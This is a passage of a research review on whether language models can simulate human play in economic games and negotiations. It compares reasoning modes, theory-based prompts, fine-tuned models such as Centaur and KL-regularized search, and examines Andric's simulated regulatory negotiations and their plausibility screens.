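Some of the models' behaviour resembled that of people. All five guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, just as conference audiences themselves guessed lower than students. None of the models' explanations identified 0 as the best strategy in the two-player version, where the lower guess always wins. Most people miss this too, and only 10 percent of undergraduates in the original experiment chose 0. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* even reports that models reasoned less deeply than people. The agents in that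 2025 study took between zero and one step of reasoning on average, though their guesses moved towards equilibrium with repetition, as people's do.

### Cooperation and the starting point

Cooperation is the hardest case for the reconciliation. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but the optimal strategy is never to cooperate, so reasoning should make models less like people.

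In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and a counterpart that answers directly. They played each game 100 times with each model, and reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair. But they had no human group of their own, and comparing their results with the figure of 37 percent changes how they should be interpreted.

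| Model pair | Cooperation, direct | Cooperation, reasoning | Distance from people, direct | Distance, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 0.63 | 0.59 |

In three of the four pairs, the reasoning model was closer to people. The human figure is an average over many experiments with different payoffs, so the small changes for DeepSeek and Claude mean little, but the changes in the first two pairs are large.

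The reconciliation leaves out the model's starting point. GPT-4o cooperated so much more than people that o1 could fall well below the human rate and still be closer to it. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated less than people, so any further reduction moved it away from them. A model that reaches the optimum differs from people by as much as people differ from the optimum, so reasoning makes it more like them only if it differed from them even more before. The button task and the gambles also fit this explanation, because in both the models' direct answers were less accurate than people's and reasoning made them more accurate than people's.

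Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model deliberated. In a one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 percent when the prompt led it through fifteen steps. In at least one trial, the steps included a reminder to ensure self-interest, which may account for some of the drop. Reasoning did not always make behaviour more uniform. When asked to share money with someone who could not refuse, GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 percent of trials, while o1, a reasoning model, varied its gifts more and gave nothing in 16 percent.

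A group of models can resemble a group of people even when none of the models behaves like a person. When Li and Shirado had two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 play the public goods game for ten rounds, cooperation started at about 58 percent and fell below 50 percent. The decline resembled the one usually seen in human groups, but it came from combining two players who almost always cooperated at first with two who rarely did. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating, while cooperation in all-o1 groups stayed at around 20 percent.

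Several results fit neither the original reconciliation nor the revised one. On SimBench, deliberation changed almost nothing. In Psych-201, post-training did the most harm in reasoning tasks, where people make many errors, and in language tasks, where they are often right. Most people know that "seaplane" is a word and "bunkpunk" is not, so post-training should have done little harm there. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are especially good at language tasks because they are models of human language, and that post-training moves them away from that purpose.

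### Evidence from newer models

Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the effect of reasoning may have changed. Affonso's data include two newer pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent of its choices without extended thinking and 26.5 percent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3 and 39.8 percent. These differences are far smaller than the 93-point drop between the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Affonso's games were mostly repeated and Li and Shirado's were not. This could explain part of the contrast, because repetition gives a calculating player a reason to cooperate.

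Affonso's study compares its strongest models, which include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one another, but it does not compare the same model with and without reasoning. Park and colleagues used a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. We would expect this error if capable models reason past the human level, but there is no base version or setting with less reasoning for comparison, so the result does not identify the cause.

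Companies rarely publish the base versions of their leading models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the Psych-201 comparison on them. But researchers can often vary how much a model reasons, and Andric argues that reasoning mode harms simulations of negotiations among several parties. The ministry could test this on its own model by having it play a bargaining game with known human results at each reasoning setting and seeing which setting comes closest to those results.

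## Whether human-like play can be built in

Comparing models and reasoning settings helps the ministry only if one of them already plays roughly as people do. Researchers have tried to make models play more like people. Some write a theory of human behaviour into the prompt, some train the model further on records of people's choices, and some compute a strategy that earns well while staying close to human play. All these methods need human data, and the ministry has none from the talks it wants to rehearse. The ministry therefore needs to know how well each method works in situations outside the human data it uses.

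### Theory in the instructions

It is easy to write a prompt that matches one experiment and no others. Manning and Horton (2026) give an example in *General Social Agents* from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Suppose people who have $20 to divide give away $6 to $9. A model told to choose randomly between 6 and 9 matches them closely. It also matches participants whose answers were held out for testing, because they played the same game. But the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. A model told to be "self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game about as well and still give away a sensible $1 or $2 out of $5. Only a test on a different game reveals that the prompt with the numbers is overfitted to one experiment.

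In Manning and Horton's method, the researcher writes candidate prompts based on a theory, finds the mixture of prompts that best matches how people play one game, and checks that mixture on a related game before using it to predict behaviour in new ones. They tried this on the 11–20 game with GPT-4o, which chose 19 in 87 percent of runs without further instructions. Seven of their ten prompts described a player who varies between certain depths of reasoning, such as one, two or three steps. The others described a player who takes the safest option, one who picks low numbers at random, and *Homo economicus*.

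They ran each prompt 100 times and chose the weights that brought the combined answers closest to those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. The player who varies between one and three steps received 47 percent of the weight, the one who varies between zero and five received 34 percent, and *Homo economicus* received none. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the students' choices was 2.7 for plain GPT-4o and 0.3 for the weighted combination.

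That match is weak evidence, since the weights came from those same choices. A stronger test used two variants of the game in which Arad and Rubinstein's students had asked for 19 much more often. In the variant where a request for 20 also earns the bonus against a request for 11, the divergence was 0.95 for plain GPT-4o and 0.28 for the mixture. In the variant where every request below 20 pays the same guaranteed amount, the divergences were 0.93 and 0.15.

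Prompts not based on a relevant theory failed this check. When Manning and Horton repeated the fitting with historical figures, 89 percent of the weight went to Julius Caesar, and the match was poor even in the original game. A mixture of players who each always ask for one fixed number matched the original game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants.

For the main test, Manning and Horton created a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, and the size and conditions of the bonus. Players compete for the bonus in some games and can both receive it in others. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to make one choice each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. Because the draw was random, the average results apply to the whole family, within sampling error.

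Manning and Horton reused the weights they had fitted months earlier. On average, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps. They preregistered the first two comparisons and added the third after readers of an online draft made suggestions. To avoid infinite log losses, they mixed 20 percent of random play into every prediction except those of the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes some.

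The mixture beat uniform guessing by a factor of only 1.22, which implies that uniform guessing beat the mixture's rivals, plain GPT-4o, Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy. Still, people chose the number the mixture rated most likely 24 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a random guess. The prompts therefore carry over to new games, but the improvement is modest. Both researchers declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations, and Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. The preregistration and the random draw give some protection against bias, though a replication by another group would give more.

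The test covers only initial play, meaning one choice with no feedback or conversation. The same prompts may not work over many rounds, because most of the weight went to players whose depth of reasoning varies. A simulated union might reason one step at the first meeting and three at the second, while real people differ from one another in more lasting ways. The ministry could adapt the method by writing prompts based on a theory of bargaining, such as Simon's aspiration levels, fitting them to past talks about reservoirs and checking them on talks about fishing quotas.

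### Training on people's choices

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt, by training it further on new data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They counted only the human responses towards the log loss, so the model learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters word their instructions.

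On participants held out of the training data, Centaur's log loss was 0.44, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 64 percent. Llama's was 0.58 (56 percent), and that of specialised models from cognitive science was 0.56 (57 percent). Centaur also improved on Llama when the experiment changed. When a treasure hunt by spaceship became one by magic carpet, Centaur's log loss was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama. In logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out, Centaur's log loss was 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama, but this is still equivalent to a probability of only 19 percent.

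Post-training usually makes models less like people, but Centaur's fine-tuning, which is also a kind of post-training, made it more like them. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, Binz and colleagues found an average improvement of d = 0.28, twice the average harm from reasoning training, whereas describing the participants had made almost no difference. The harm therefore seems to come from what developers usually train models to do, not from further training itself.

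But predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing a whole game. Suppose a union rejects a cap at nine meetings and accepts it at the tenth. A model that always predicts that the union will repeat its previous answer correctly predicts eight of the last nine answers. If the same model plays the union, it never accepts the cap, so every simulated negotiation ends in deadlock.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure when Centaur responded to its own earlier choices. In one task, one option paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these odds swapped after 50 rounds. People usually switch within several rounds. Centaur predicted single choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it switched less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The evidence is somewhat weaker because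 the single choices it predicted came from a standard learning model, not from people.

In another of their tasks, Namazova and colleagues used human data, which showed that people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored similarly. The results may disagree because Binz and colleagues looked at total earnings and an estimate of each player's tendency to explore, while Namazova and colleagues followed the share of good choices from round to round. Players can earn similar amounts while choosing differently, as in the 11–20 game, where Centaur also failed to match people.

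*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur for modelling behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. Namazova and colleagues reply, in effect, that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, which seems right for the ministry's purpose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret a fine-tuned model's performance without examining its training data. This objection matters more to the ministry, because success on tasks that resemble the training data is a poor guide to performance in talks that differ from it.

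Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, measured how the benefit of fine-tuning shrinks as the test moves away from the training data. They collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 social science experiments. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between Llama 3 8B's answers and people's answers, with every answer scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the typical distance between the human answers and a random resample of them.

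| What was new in the test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Uniform guess | Human resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| Questions | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

When the model had been fine-tuned on other conditions of the same study, its error was no larger than sampling noise. Fine-tuning helped much less on studies the model had never seen. Qwen2.5-14B did best on these, with its error falling 26 percent, from 0.205 to 0.151. But the untuned Qwen was no better than a uniform guess, and GPT-4o reached 0.161 without fine-tuning when its prompt included five examples.

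Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen's accuracy for individuals in new studies, from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. There was the same conflict in the 11–20 game between guessing individuals' choices and matching their distribution. Training Qwen instead to distinguish between people of different backgrounds raised accuracy to 74.0 percent but reduced the distance between the distributions only to 0.181. The first method is therefore better for a ministry that wants to count outcomes, even though it lowers individual accuracy.

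### Newer models and repeated games

Researchers have since widened the training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) surveys models trained on behavioural science articles and on social media. It also describes GeCCo, a method that uses no fine-tuning. A language model writes a theory of the participants' behaviour as computer code, which researchers can read. The code predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur did.

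*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with human data from the MobLab platform. The models included Centaur, the Socrates models from Kolluri and colleagues, and OSim-8B, which was trained on conversation, role play and simulated social interaction. In one test, the models made the first move in a game. In another, they saw a person's moves so far and predicted the next. The table shows Wasserstein distances from the human data and, in the last column, the average error for individuals, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

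| Model | First move (distance) | Next move (distance) | Next move (individual error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 16.9 | 11.1 | 23.3 |
| Socrates (Llama 3 8B, standard fine-tuning) | 16.3 | 21.3 | 39.5 |
| OSim-8B | 21.9 | 12.4 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 10.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 11.5 | 17.7 |

Centaur and this version of Socrates were among the best at first moves, although DeepSeek V3.2 did as well as Centaur without special training. None of the three models trained on behaviour had an advantage at next moves, not even OSim-8B, which was trained on interaction. GPT-4.1, which does not use a reasoning mode, came closest to the human distribution.

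Across all the tasks where Huang and colleagues compared distributions, the standard deviation of Centaur's answers was 93 percent of the human figure, compared with 53 to 70 percent for the leading general models. Centaur ranked second of the 20 models for distributions and eighteenth for individuals. It was also poor at strategic play, winning only 4 percent of its beauty contests against recorded human players, while the best models won 17 percent.

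Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on a broader mixture of games, surveys and articles. The models improved by 46 to 63 percent on distributions and by 4 to 12 percent on individuals, so the two goals do not always conflict. However, most of the games in the test were also in the training data, with different players. The ministry would need a model to handle a new dispute as well as new negotiators.

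### Combining payoff and imitation

Fine-tuning ignores how much an action earns, except as far as people's choices reflect it. Another approach gives a player credit for its payoff and charges it for departing from human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a model of people gives to action a, Q(a) the expected payoff of that action, and π(a) the probability that the simulated player takes it. The player maximises

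Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)],

where the second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. (Both letters had other meanings in the earlier formulas for noisy choice and steps of reasoning.)

To find the best π, define π\*(a) = τ(a)exp(Q(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of τ(a)exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives Q(a) = λ ln[π\*(a)/τ(a)] + λ ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels τ and leaves

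λ ln Z − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π\*(a)].

The player cannot change the first term. The sum in the second is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. The best strategy is therefore

π(a) ∝ τ(a)exp(Q(a)/λ).

Each action's weight is its human probability τ multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff. If τ is the same for every action, this is the quantal response formula, with 1/λ setting how sharply choices respond to payoffs. An action that people never take stays at probability zero, however high its payoff.

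Suppose the farmers' union can accept an offer, make a counter-offer or walk out, with payoffs of 2, 3 and 0, and that real unions choose these actions 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time.

| λ | Accept | Counter-offer | Walk out | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 54% | 30% | 17% | 1.97 |
| 1 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 2.43 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |

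As λ goes from very large to very small, the player changes from a pure imitator to a solver. At λ = 1, walkouts nearly disappear because they earn nothing. If the ministry's payoffs included only water and not the union's resentment of an unfair offer, this method would remove many of the breakdowns the ministry wants to count.

Adding payoffs can improve the match to human play because imitation models miss some of the planning that people do. If τ described people perfectly, adding payoffs could only make the match worse. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed the improvement in chess by letting Maia, the program trained on human games, search ahead while staying close to its own predictions of human moves. This is the later method mentioned above that did slightly better than imitation alone. With the best setting,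 accuracy in predicting human moves rose from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for weaker players and from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for stronger ones, who presumably plan further ahead. In Go, it rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent for professionals. Many settings also made the programs much stronger than pure imitation. The formula describes the search in chess and Go only approximately, because that search measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

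Jacob and colleagues applied the formula more directly to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and move at the same time. They used the version without messages between players. Each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, so the algorithm plays the same turn against itself many times, adjusting each player's strategy. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitators. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 percent better and predicted human moves about 6 percent more accurately than search with no penalty. Two programs trained without the penalty predicted only 29 and 38 percent of human moves.

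This method is harder to transfer to a new game than a prompt is, because each game requires an estimate of every payoff and a model of how people play it. Jacob and colleagues could get the payoffs from the rules and programs that evaluate positions, and they had large archives of human games. The ministry would have to guess what a walkout is worth to the union, and an error in that guess would directly change the number of failed talks.

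### One-shot choices, repeated play and negotiation

Theory-based prompts are the best-supported method for simulating one-shot choices in games, because Manning and Horton tested them on a random sample of games that were new to the model. Fine-tuning has better support for simulating answers to survey questions, especially when the training data include other conditions from the same study.

The evidence for repeated play is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, penalised search predicted the next move from positions that people had reached. Jacob and colleagues also let their programs play whole games, but measured how well the programs played, not how closely their games resembled human ones. Centaur has been tested on the harder task of producing whole sequences of choices, in tasks for one person, and the results conflict. A researcher could use any of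 the three methods to simulate repeated play, but would have to compare complete simulated games with human ones before relying on it.

None of these experiments tested negotiation in ordinary language. Manning and Horton's players never spoke to each other, Kolluri and colleagues' participants answered closed questions, and the Diplomacy players could not exchange messages. Researchers have also changed how simulated negotiators work without fitting them to human data. Andric, for instance, gave them a written notebook. Prompts based on a theory of bargaining would be the easiest place for the ministry to start, since they need only a modest number of past disputes. The staff would have to keep some of those disputes out of the fitting, so that they could simulate them from the first meeting to the last and count how often the simulated parties fail to agree where the real parties reached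 agreement.

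## A test in simulated negotiations over regulation

Andric's experiment comes close to what the ministry has in mind. Language models play the parties to a regulatory dispute, argue in ordinary language, and either settle or leave the decision to an authority. Andric interprets the same 495 main runs differently in the study's two versions. In April 2026 Andric concluded that reasoning makes such simulations worse and that a structured notebook makes them better. The revised version, *Diversity Without Fidelity*, adds controls run as late as July. In it, Andric concludes that reasoning leaves the endings unchanged and that the notebook does not make them realistic.

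### Five parties, fifteen turns

Two of the three cases concern a proposed limit on financial trading. Its opponents are divided in one and united in the other. In the third, the parties negotiate over emergency cuts to the electricity supply. The extent of the authority's powers is somewhat unclear in all three cases.

Five agents take part in each run, which lasts at most 15 turns. On each turn, one agent writes a public message and labels it with one of five actions: support the current proposal, oppose it without offering an alternative, counter with a changed proposal, concede a point, or exit. If the agents do not settle, the authority decides whatever remains unresolved.

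Andric ran each case under three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents had no private reflection beyond the prompt. In the second, they used the model's built-in reasoning mode. In the third, each agent kept a short private notebook with five fields: its own concessions, the other side's concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played under all three conditions, and GPT-4.1 played under only the plain and notebook conditions. Andric ran each combination of model, condition and case 15 times, for a total of 495 runs.

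A fixed set of rules, rather than another language model, classifies how each run ended. A compromise is a negotiated middle ground, and a consensus is broad agreement with no important dispute left. A run that reaches neither counts as an authority decision if at least five turns have passed and the authority is still taking part. The rules also include deadlock, but no run ended that way because every unresolved negotiation passed to the authority. Changing the minimum to four or six turns did not affect how any of the Gemini or DeepSeek runs were classified.

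### Endings with and without the notebook

Without the notebook, only one of 315 runs ended in agreement, a plain run with GPT-4.1. The other 179 plain runs and all 135 runs in reasoning mode ended with no agreement. With the notebook, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. The table shows the results for two models in the trading case with divided opponents.

| Model | Condition | Variety of actions (bits) | Runs in which an agent softened | Agreements in 15 runs |
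|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Plain | 0.02 | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Reasoning | 0.35 | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Notebook | 0.99 | 100% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Plain | 0.06 | 13% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoning | 0.86 | 67% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Notebook | 1.33 | 93% | 14 |

The variety of actions is the Shannon entropy of the five labels within a run, −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of turns on which agents chose action a. It is 0 if every turn is a counter-proposal, 1 if the turns divide evenly between two actions, and 2.32 if all five actions are equally common. An agent softens if it first opposes or counters and later concedes or supports.

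Across the three cases, Gemini's agents reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs with the notebook and in none without it. With a model that behaved the same way, the ministry's staff would count about 190 compromises in 200 simulated talks if they gave the agents the notebook's five headings to fill in, and none otherwise.

### Varied moves, identical endings

The runs that failed did so in very different ways. In the first trading case, GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode made a counter-proposal on every one of its 225 turns, so all 15 runs had the same sequence of actions. In each of the other two cases, all 15 runs also shared one sequence. In one run of the first case, an agent refused on the opening turn to endorse a direction that might later allow unlimited exemptions, and on the last turn another agent was still objecting to open-ended exemptions.

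DeepSeek's agents bargained much more actively in the electricity case. In reasoning mode, their variety of actions was 1.26 bits, no two of the 15 runs followed the same sequence, and agents softened in 14 runs. They never settled, though. They partly agreed on a two-tier framework but kept adding exemptions for themselves and striking out one another's clauses on who would bear the costs. On the final turn of one run, the agent for the public interest wrote, "I must surgically remove FIC's cost-recovery clause while preserving the operational core".

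A researcher who checked only whether the agents varied their moves and made concessions would have approved DeepSeek and rejected GPT-5.2. The two are equally uninformative for a ministry that wants to count outcomes, because both predict that every negotiation will fail. The difference would matter if the staff also read the transcripts, because DeepSeek's could show them which clauses the parties might dispute. Without human transcripts, however, they could not know whether real parties would dispute the same ones.

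Technical errors explain little of this. Reasoning mode produced more replies that the program could not read, and in the first trading case the parse success rate was 27 percent for Gemini and 47 percent for DeepSeek. But when Andric dropped every run with an error, the remaining runs without the notebook still ended overwhelmingly with the authority.

### What the notebook changes

The notebook differs from the plain condition in several ways, so Andric tested them separately. Agents with the notebook could write up to 1,024 tokens per turn, while plain agents were originally limited to 384. When Andric raised the plain limit to 1,024, all 15 runs still ended with the authority in each of the six combinations of case and model for Gemini and DeepSeek.

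The original notebook seems to help agents agree because they keep track of the bargaining itself, including who has given up what, and not just because private notes give each agent a memory of its own. Andric tried three other notebooks with five fields on subjects unrelated to the bargaining; one covered only the form of the messages, such as tone, clarity and format. With each of the three, Gemini's agents again failed to agree in any of the 15 runs. A version of the original notebook with neutral labels still produced mostly compromises, so loaded wording is not the whole explanation. A field for an agent's own concessions may also prompt the model to make some.

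Changing the sampling temperature did not change how the negotiations ended. Andric ran Gemini ten times under each condition at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. At every temperature, all the plain and reasoning runs ended with the authority, and all the notebook runs ended in compromise.

Changing the case had a moderate effect. When one party received more uncompromising private instructions, Gemini's agents with the notebook agreed in 11 of 15 runs, down from all 15. Agreement with the notebook therefore depends partly on what the parties want, which is a point in its favour. Reasoning runs still never ended in agreement, either with the uncompromising party or in a version that made the authority's power slightly clearer.

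### Scripted negotiators

The revised version adds negotiators that follow short programs and use no language model. They play under the same rules, so they show whether those rules allow agreement. Variety in this table is measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scripted players | Agreements in 15 runs | Variety of actions | Runs in which an agent softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede as time runs out | 14 | 0.39 | 93% |
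| The same, with 10% random actions | 13 | 0.49 | 100% |
| A mixture of types, without hardliners | 13 | 0.38 | 100% |
| Satisficers | 7 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Reciprocators | 0 | 0.12 | 67% |
| Hardliners | 0 | 0.00 | 0% |

A simple rule that softens as the deadline approaches leads to agreement almost every time, so neither the turn limit nor the classification forces runs to end with the authority.

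Andric compares GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode to the hardliners and DeepSeek to the reciprocators, who respond to what the others do and who made some concessions in 10 of their 15 runs without reaching agreement. DeepSeek resembles the reciprocators only partly, because its agents varied their actions far more. Their variation was 1.26 bits out of a maximum of 2.32, a ratio of 0.54, which is higher than for any of the scripted groups, including the two that agreed 13 times.

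The reciprocators also weaken Andric's April explanation that reasoning puts models under "game-solving pressure" and drives them towards a coherent strategic solution. Reciprocators do not solve the game, and they presumably fail to agree because each waits for someone else to move first, a habit that people have too. A complete absence of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model has calculated its best strategy.

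*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt, because the models it tested were not good solvers either. They accurately inferred what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the final terms. When the models had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

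### A screen with two sides

Andric has no data from human groups who negotiated the same cases, so the study cannot measure how far the simulated endings are from human ones. It instead uses a plausibility screen, which rejects a model if its failure rate is too extreme for any comparable group of people. The screen can rule out some bad simulations but may miss others.

Fifteen failures in 15 runs do not prove that the true failure rate is 100 percent. The Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are compatible with the result. It includes every rate p for which the observed share is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of runs. When every run fails, the observed share is 1, so the condition is

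1 − p ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 3.84p/n, which rearranges to

p ≥ n/(n + 3.84).

With 15 runs, the lower bound on the failure rate is 15/(15 + 3.84), or 0.80. As a check, a process that fails 80 percent of the time would produce 15 failures in a row 3.5 percent of the time. For GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode, which failed in all 45 runs across the three cases, the bound rises to 0.92.

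In the bargaining research that Andric cites, people fail to agree far less than 80 percent of the time, so every group of 15 runs that all ended without agreement fails the screen. This result doesn't require a precise human rate, but it does depend on the prompt, because the interval covers only chance variation between runs of one model in one case. Fifteen identical sequences from GPT-5.2 are almost no evidence of how it would respond to a differently worded case.

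In the revision, Andric also applies the screen in the other direction. By the same formula, 15 agreements in 15 runs imply a true failure rate of at most 20 percent. Gemini with the notebook agreed in 43 of 45 runs and DeepSeek in 41 of 45. People negotiating under pressure, with conflicting mandates and an authority ready to step in, would probably fail more often than that, so by this screen the notebook condition is implausible too.

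This second failure is less certain than the first. The April version cites research on negotiated rulemaking, in which a regulator and the affected parties draft a rule together, and those committees often reach consensus or come close to it. If such committees are the right comparison, a failure rate of 5 or 10 percent might be about right. Also, not all the models compromised nearly every time. The two OpenAI models agreed in 57 of their 90 notebook runs, and GPT-5.2 agreed in only 5 of 15 in the first trading case. Rates like these are within the range that people might show, but the scripted satisficers, which could not write a sentence, were also within that range, agreeing in 7 of 15 runs.

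### How the revision changes the claim

The April version mainly compared agents that had reasoning but no notebook with agents that had a notebook but no reasoning, so this comparison could not separate the effects of the two. Plain agents, which had neither, failed just as often as the reasoning agents, so the notebook accounts for the difference in endings. The April version already included these data and acknowledged that plain agents "often" ended up in the same place, but it still presented reasoning as the cause of the harm.

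If anything, reasoning made the course of DeepSeek's negotiations look more human. In the first trading case, it raised the share of runs with softening from 13 to 67 percent. The title of the April version, *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation*, therefore overstates its main results.

The revised conclusion that reasoning leaves the endings unchanged also needs a qualification. Without the notebook, agents almost never agreed, so reasoning could hardly have lowered the number of agreements. A drop was possible only where some runs were succeeding, as in the April version's test that gave agents in the first trading case both the notebook and reasoning mode.

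| Model | Agreements in 15 runs, notebook only | Agreements in 15 runs, notebook and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 |

Reasoning reduced the number of runs ending in agreement for all three models, from 34 to 19 in total. The drop for DeepSeek could easily be chance, but a drop as large as Gemini's would be very unlikely if reasoning had no effect. So reasoning can make simulated parties less willing to settle, at least in this case. That doesn't necessarily make the simulation worse, since Gemini's results pass the two-sided screen with reasoning (7 agreements in 15 runs) but not without it (15 in 15).

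The distinction between good play and human-like play still holds after the revision, because it never depended on reasoning being harmful. But the revision does not support a simple rule the ministry might have drawn from the April version, which was to turn reasoning off and add a notebook. Turning reasoning off accomplishes nothing on its own, and adding the notebook replaces one extreme forecast with another, at least for Gemini and DeepSeek.

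### Whether holding out is reasonable

The simulated parties may have had good reason to refuse a deal, since in these cases they lose nothing by waiting for the authority to decide. Suppose the farmers' union expects the ministry's decree to allow its members 60 percent of their current pumping. It should then refuse a deal at 58 percent, unless it would lose more than 2 points by waiting. If every party is slightly optimistic about the decree, no deal will satisfy all of them.

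People react to such a fallback too. In the experiments in Kritikos's *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, about 10 percent of negotiations failed when failure left both sides with nothing, compared with one in three when an arbitrator was free to choose any award. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues likewise found in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* that people reached agreement more often when disputes cost them more money.

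These experiments partly support the objection. People hold out more when they have a free fallback, so a simulation in which a third of negotiations failed would not be suspicious. But when a free arbitrator was available, people still reached agreement in two-thirds of negotiations, while the simulated parties almost never did. The comparison is rough because the people were dividing a sum of money, whereas Andric's agents were arguing over the text of a rule.

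The models' own behaviour is harder to reconcile with a calculated refusal to settle. The notebook changed how the negotiations ended without changing what the authority would do or how much the agents would lose by leaving the decision to it. Plain agents also held out as firmly as agents that had deliberated. Andric varied how clear the authority's power was, but not how much the agents would lose by relying on it. A direct test would increase that loss and see whether the agents began to settle.

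The type of fallback could matter as much as its cost. In Kritikos's experiments, disputes rose only slightly when the arbitrator had to choose one of the two sides' final offers, and the share of equal splits doubled to 80 percent. A ministry that described its decree to the agents only as "a decision by the authority" would leave out how the authority decides, which has a large effect on how people negotiate.

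### Other protocols and the search for a replication

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Andric's experiment. This is a serious gap because all three cases have the same five actions, turn limit and fallback, and the four models are older and mostly smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The closest comparison is *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), in which five parties negotiate over a project with five issues for at most 15 rounds. Each party has private scores for every option and should accept no less than the score it receives if the talks fail. A deal needs the support of four of the five parties, one of which secretly wants the talks to fail. Every game contains at least one deal that the other four should accept.

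| Model | Reasoning | Games ending in agreement | Agreements below some party's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 47.0% | 0% |
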